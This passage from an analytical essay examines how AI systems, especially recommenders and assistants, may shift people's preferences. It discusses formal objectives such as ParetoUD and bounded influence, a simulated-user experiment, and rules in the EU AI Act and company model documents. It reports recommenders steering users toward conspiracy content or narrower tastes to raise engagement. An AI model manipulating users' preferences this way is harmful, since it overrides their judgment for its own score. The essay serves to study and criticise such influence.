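The system should now show Bob conspiracy content, although he would probably have stayed as he was, because the altered Bob's tastes are so strong that his 40% chance of existing outweighs the original Bob's 60%. This baseline also includes whatever influence his friends, family and newspapers would have had on him, so it is natural only in the sense that this system had no part in it.

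**Constrained real-time reward.** Here the system may satisfy people as they are at each step, but it must leave the probabilities of their later cognitive states exactly as an inactive system would. This rules out all influence by definition, including most of what people want from a tutor or a therapist and any help for Charlie with his unhealthy patterns of thought. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. A real assistant could hardly meet it, because its mere presence would change its users' experiences, as Russell said of household robots and their owners.

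**ParetoUD.** This objective permits influence if nobody among the person's possible selves objects. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach under some policy,

expected total score of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected total score of inaction, judged by θ

Bob's original self scores three steps of conspiracy content at −300 and three steps of inaction at 30, so he vetoes the conspiracy content. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

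ParetoUD has a clear advantage over a ban on all influence, because it would let an assistant teach someone a skill that she wants now and would be glad of later. But it also gives a veto to every version of her that the assistant could bring about. Suppose an assistant could teach Nora French, but could also, by acting quite differently, turn her into someone who despises foreign languages. That second Nora could veto the lessons, even though the assistant has no plan to create her.

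The veto also never blocks inaction, because inaction can't be worse than itself. It passes even though the altered Bob loses heavily from it. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would therefore often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice for a feed of conspiracy videos, but less so for an assistant that could help a woman question what her neighbours taught her about wife-beating, if she would currently prefer that it didn't.

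### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. After exercising, she scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired and won't like it.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the states, the actions and their effects, so any objective that uses only the mathematics must treat the two alike. An objective that leaves Bob alone also leaves Diana on the sofa, and one that gets Diana to exercise also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would want to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that nudging Diana may be wrong, since she may have good reasons for wanting peace. They conclude that even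 if each case has a correct answer, the formal structure may not reveal it.

One could reply that the model leaves out facts that would separate the two cases. Perhaps the conspiracy videos Bob watches contain lies, whereas Diana set up the trainer herself last week and can switch it off. Carroll and colleagues agree that a fuller description could help, but doubt that designers can collect everything that matters and turn it into scores. The reply also concedes their main point, because the missing facts concern how the change comes about, as in Ammann's test of whether the person determines the process herself, and someone has to decide which of those facts count.

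*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to the way AI researchers represent what people want, as a ranking of options that doesn't record where it came from or why someone holds it. A person who puts her career before her relationships produces the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Such a model also treats a society's rejection of slavery as merely a change in preferences, no different in kind from a change back to accepting it.

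Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would record people's reasons and distinguish lasting values from fads and addictions. Such a model should also distinguish a change that someone would endorse on reflection from one that outside pressure produced. This would give a system some of the information missing from the cases of Bob and Diana. But the contrast between ambition and social pressure is too simple, because the ambition probably came from other people too. Benson's student would also endorse her concern with her looks on reflection. A thick model would need a theory of which social influences undermine a person's judgment, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

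### A feed chosen at random

Even a purely descriptive measure of influence requires a comparison with an inactive system, but a recommender has to show something, so it isn't obvious what inaction would mean. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news, such as a feed based on users' votes might show, as the inactive option, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, some of the same researchers (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) asked how people's preferences would develop "naturally". Their ideal was a user who could access and take in all existing content, so that no recommender's selection would limit her. Since no such person exists, they substituted a user whose recommender picks items at random.

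They tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences they could observe directly. One recommender learned only to maximise engagement over time. Another also had to choose items that users would have liked under their initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The figures are average total scores for the items users picked.

| Preferences used for scoring | Engagement only | With the extra requirements |
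|---|---|---|
| Those the users actually developed | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed with a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only recommender drove users towards one narrow set of preferences, where their choices were easier to predict. They ended up enjoying things they would have found worthless at the start. The other recommender avoided most of this but got about 30% less engagement, which a company might not consider a small loss.

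The improvement in the lower two rows isn't surprising, since the researchers trained the recommender on those measures. It shows that a recommender can learn to stay near a baseline, at least with simulated users, but it doesn't show that the baseline is a good one.

A random feed removes the recommender's ability to steer users, just as a cafeteria director gives up steering diners when she draws lots to decide the order of the food, but other influences remain. If four in ten videos in the library are about cars, a user will see a lot of cars. Her family and friends have also helped to form her tastes. Like Elster's fox, who stopped wanting what he couldn't get, the simulated users adjusted their preferences towards what they expected the feed to offer, so even those with a random feed moved away from their initial preferences.

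Carroll and colleagues call the random feed an approximation, and they reject keeping preferences fixed as a goal. They treat changes close to this baseline as probably safe and flag the rest for investigation, knowing that some flagged changes will be harmless. Using a baseline this way is easier to defend than treating it as a description of who someone really is.

### A budget for influence

One condition of Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment, called bounded influence, limits how much an AI system may change people's preferences. Designers choose a reference policy, which is some other way the system could behave, or what a human in its place would do. At each time t, they estimate the distance Δ(t) between the preferences they expect under the actual system and those they expect under the reference policy. The system must then satisfy two limits:

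- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, where B is the total influence budget
- Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, where δ is the step limit

Suppose Margaret gives 2% of her income to charity and would have continued to do so without her assistant. In the first month, the assistant persuades her to give 2.5%, and it never mentions charity again. The distance between what she gives and what she would have given is 0.5 percentage points every month. With a step limit of 0.5 and a cumulative budget of 6, the assistant stays within both limits for a year, then exceeds the budget in the thirteenth month without having done anything more to influence her giving.

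The budget therefore counts how long a change lasts as well as its size. That makes sense if the change was bad, but it also penalizes every lasting improvement. Kanwal and Tran intend the step limit to control the speed of change, but their formula limits Margaret's distance from the reference at any moment, so she can cover that whole distance overnight. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare Δ(t) with Δ(t − 1).

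Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can also miss large effects. For example, Nora's assistant might have an even chance of making her much more religious or equally hostile to religion. On a simple numerical scale, the two possibilities cancel out and the formula gives a distance of zero. Kanwal and Tran leave the measure of distance open, but mention measures that compare whole distributions for cases where designers represent preferences as probabilities. To detect the effect on Nora, designers would need to compare the full range of ways she might turn out under each policy.

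The reference policy matters more than any of these details. If Margaret would otherwise have talked to a friend who raises money for a malaria charity, she might have ended up giving 3%. Compared with that conversation, the assistant that took her from 2% to 2.5% made her less generous. Kanwal and Tran say the right reference depends on the context. It might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

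They also admit that a reference of no intervention suits the aim of preventing manipulation, but fails where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. Relational theorists raised the same difficulty about women who have absorbed oppressive norms. Someone has to judge that a norm is harmful before choosing a reference that would let a system weaken it. The formula can be useful for making that judgment visible and holding a company to it, but it can't replace the person who judges.

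Bounded influence is one of five conditions, and the others cover some of its gaps. A system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, which would forbid winning Bob over with falsehoods. It must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and longer-term values. When it is uncertain what a person wants, it should keep their options open. The person must also endorse what happened, judged by the preferences they end up with. Alice would easily meet this last condition, so it has no force without the limits on influence.

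### What do current rules protect?

Lawmakers and AI companies have written rules to limit AI influence without an agreed baseline. A rule might protect people's current preferences, their ability to decide for themselves, or fair relations between them and whoever runs the system.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, mainly protects the ability to decide. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

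So the law uses a baseline too, but a modest one. A court has to ask what a person would have decided without the technique, but it can ignore how she came by the values she would have used to decide. This makes the rule workable for people whom others have shaped, but it also means that the rule doesn't cover most changes in values. If Nora's assistant slowly drew her towards a convent, she might struggle to show that it had used a prohibited technique, or that a religious life was a significant harm. Alice has a better case if her diet damages her health, though she would still have to show that soothing her was manipulative.

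The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which works openly and respects people's autonomy. They also say that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone intending it, which helps with the problem Graff raised about algorithms and intentions. The Act's preamble adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, shouldn't count as harmful manipulation in themselves. This gives older influences some of the advantage from being familiar that the sceptic objects to.

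A neighbouring provision, Article 5(1)(b), comes closer to protecting fair relations. It prohibits systems that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it does not list temporary loneliness.

By contrast, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tell the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. They also tell it to help people pursue their own goals, which gives present preferences some weight without requiring the assistant to preserve them. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. This protects some of the other relationships in which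 people form and test their preferences. But a ban on pursuing an agenda doesn't cover Bob's case very well, because a system can change people simply because the change raised its score in training, without pursuing any view about what they should believe.

The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 says most about the ability to decide. Anthropic asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also warns that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch the timing of the remarks to Nora, but it is less likely to catch gentle, open encouragement of the kind Alice received.

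The constitution accepts reliance on Claude when the user would endorse it on reflection, so it still faces the problem that a change in a person can lead them to endorse that change. Unlike the tests for individuals, it also addresses scale. It warns that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

Both company documents state aims, but only separate evidence can show whether the models meet them. The companies also write the documents and can revise them at any time. This kind of control can affect users directly, as it did when Replika's maker changed the personalities of their companions. A user may have no say in what her assistant will be like next year, even if it respects her judgment in every conversation.
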